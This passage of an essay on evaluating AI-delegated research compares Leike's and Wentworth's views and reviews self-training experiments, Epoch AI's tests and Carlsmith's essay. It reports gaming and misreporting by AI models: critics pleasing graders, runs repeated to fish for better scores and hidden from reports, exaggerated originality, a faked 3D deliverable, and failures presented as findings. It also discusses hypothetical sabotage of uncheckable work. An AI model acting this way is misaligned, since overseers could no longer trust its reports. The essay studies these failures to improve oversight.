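Still, the result supports Wentworth's worry. Just as manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, training can't discourage faults that the grader doesn't notice. An AI critic helps the grader notice more, but a reward-seeking author still has no reason to avoid faults the grader still misses. Critics can also learn to please a grader, like the one in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues that won by writing longer objections.

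### When a model marks its own work

If people can't judge a model's answers, developers could let the model judge them and train it on the ones it approves. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't truthfully say that, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is false, so Bob is a knight.

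In one version, a model solved a puzzle, criticised its solution and tried again. Training then favoured revised solutions that the model labelled correct over earlier ones it labelled wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on its own judgements | After one round of training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
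| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 12B model came very close to the result with true answers, which is encouraging because larger models may do better still. But that result came from only one round of true answers. After a second round, on harder puzzles, the 4B model rose from 46.6% to 53.3%, and the 12B model might also have improved further.

Each further round of training a model on its own judgements helped less. With a simpler method without the revisions, the 4B model reached 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Starting with easy puzzles and moving to harder ones brought it to 44.8%.

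Qi and colleagues think the remaining gap comes mainly from the model's mistakes in judging its own answers. When a model approves one of its own wrong answers, training makes that answer more likely. Training on its own judgements also mostly improved the model's ability to give answers it could already find. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries hardly changed.

Even the larger Gemma 3 27B found it difficult to check a proposed solution to one of these puzzles, though this should be easy because it only means comparing the solution with each statement. The gains were smaller on a broader set of mathematics and science questions, where a wrong argument can look plausible. Accuracy on one standard mathematics test rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. The researchers suspect that poor judgement was the problem here too, but they couldn't rule out that the practice questions were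 too different from the test.

### Research that has no score

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

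The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for using AI to judge unscored research, because such a judge would reject the better work. The same models might still be usable as critics, since a model that misjudges overall quality can still point out a specific mistake that a person can confirm.

An earlier round of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows why that could be useful. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra measured other models' abilities but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. As Wentworth would expect, someone who read only the conclusion might never think to ask about the limit. But once a critic mentioned it, anyone with the records could confirm the mistake in minutes, as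 Leike would expect.

Even when an AI's work can be scored, someone still has to read it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way to train AI models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores. Fable wrote in its records that some of these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its repeated runs out of its report entirely. Both also exaggerated how original their methods were. The researchers had to check every result, which used up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

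The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, compared AI and human work in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One task asked GPT-5.5 for a 3D model of a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. The paper also describes an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, but concludes that human judges are still necessary.

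In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers how people could evaluate alignment research delegated to AI. He separates empirical work, such as training a model and measuring how it behaves, from conceptual work, such as reasoning about what a much more capable AI might do. Researchers can repeat an experiment, but they can usually assess a conceptual argument only by thinking it through, and experts in the field often disagree about which arguments are good.

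People can also evaluate the process that produced the research, for example by studying whether the AI is honest and how it reasons. Carlsmith hopes that AI can start with empirical research, which people can check more easily than conceptual work, and use it to develop better ways of overseeing AI. Those methods might then let people trust AI with conceptual work too.

He warns that this could fail if an AI secretly has aims of its own, since it could do honest work where people can check it but sabotage the work they can't check. Results from Højmark and colleagues suggest a related problem that doesn't require secret aims. If a model's good behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants, its record on checkable research is weaker evidence about how it will behave when nobody can grade its work.

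### What would change their minds?

Leike and Wentworth disagree less than their slogans suggest. Leike doubts that people will always know when to trust an assistant, and Wentworth still sees a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI. He also says that his view is very testable but that the tests would be costly.

| Question | Would favour Leike and Christiano | Would favour Wentworth |
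|---|---|---|
| Do buyers miss important faults? | Long investigations of randomly chosen work find few | They find many |
| Can people confirm a fault once a critic describes it? | Most reviewers soon agree | They still disagree after seeing the evidence |
| Do critics keep up with better authors? | They catch as many of the new models' errors as of the old ones' | They catch fewer, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues |
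| Do models aim to please the grader? | Safety-trained models behave much the same whatever they believe it wants | Their behaviour depends on it more as training continues |

The first test could start with 60 pieces of delegated research that reviewers had approved. Experts would spend weeks on each one looking for important faults. If they found none, the share of all approved work with faults they could find would probably be below 5%, because if it were 5% or more, the chance of finding none in 60 pieces would be less than 5%. If they found faults in half, Wentworth would be right about how much buyers miss. But if the original reviewers then read the experts' criticisms and quickly agreed, Leike would still have good reason to think that better critics could solve the problem.

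Leike suggests a test that takes less work. People or AI systems add a flaw to a real answer, and reviewers see either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI critic's help. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws in this way. But somebody has to think of each flaw before planting it, so the test can't measure how often people miss kinds of problems nobody knows to look for.

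Carlsmith's plan depends on whether good judgement about checkable research carries over to conceptual arguments, so it needs a different test. Researchers could ask AI systems to argue about questions that a planned experiment will settle, and have judges pick the better arguments before the results come in. If the judges usually picked the side that proved right, researchers would have more reason to trust them on questions that no experiment can settle yet. If they did no better than chance, even excellent empirical research by AI would be a poor reason to trust its conceptual work.
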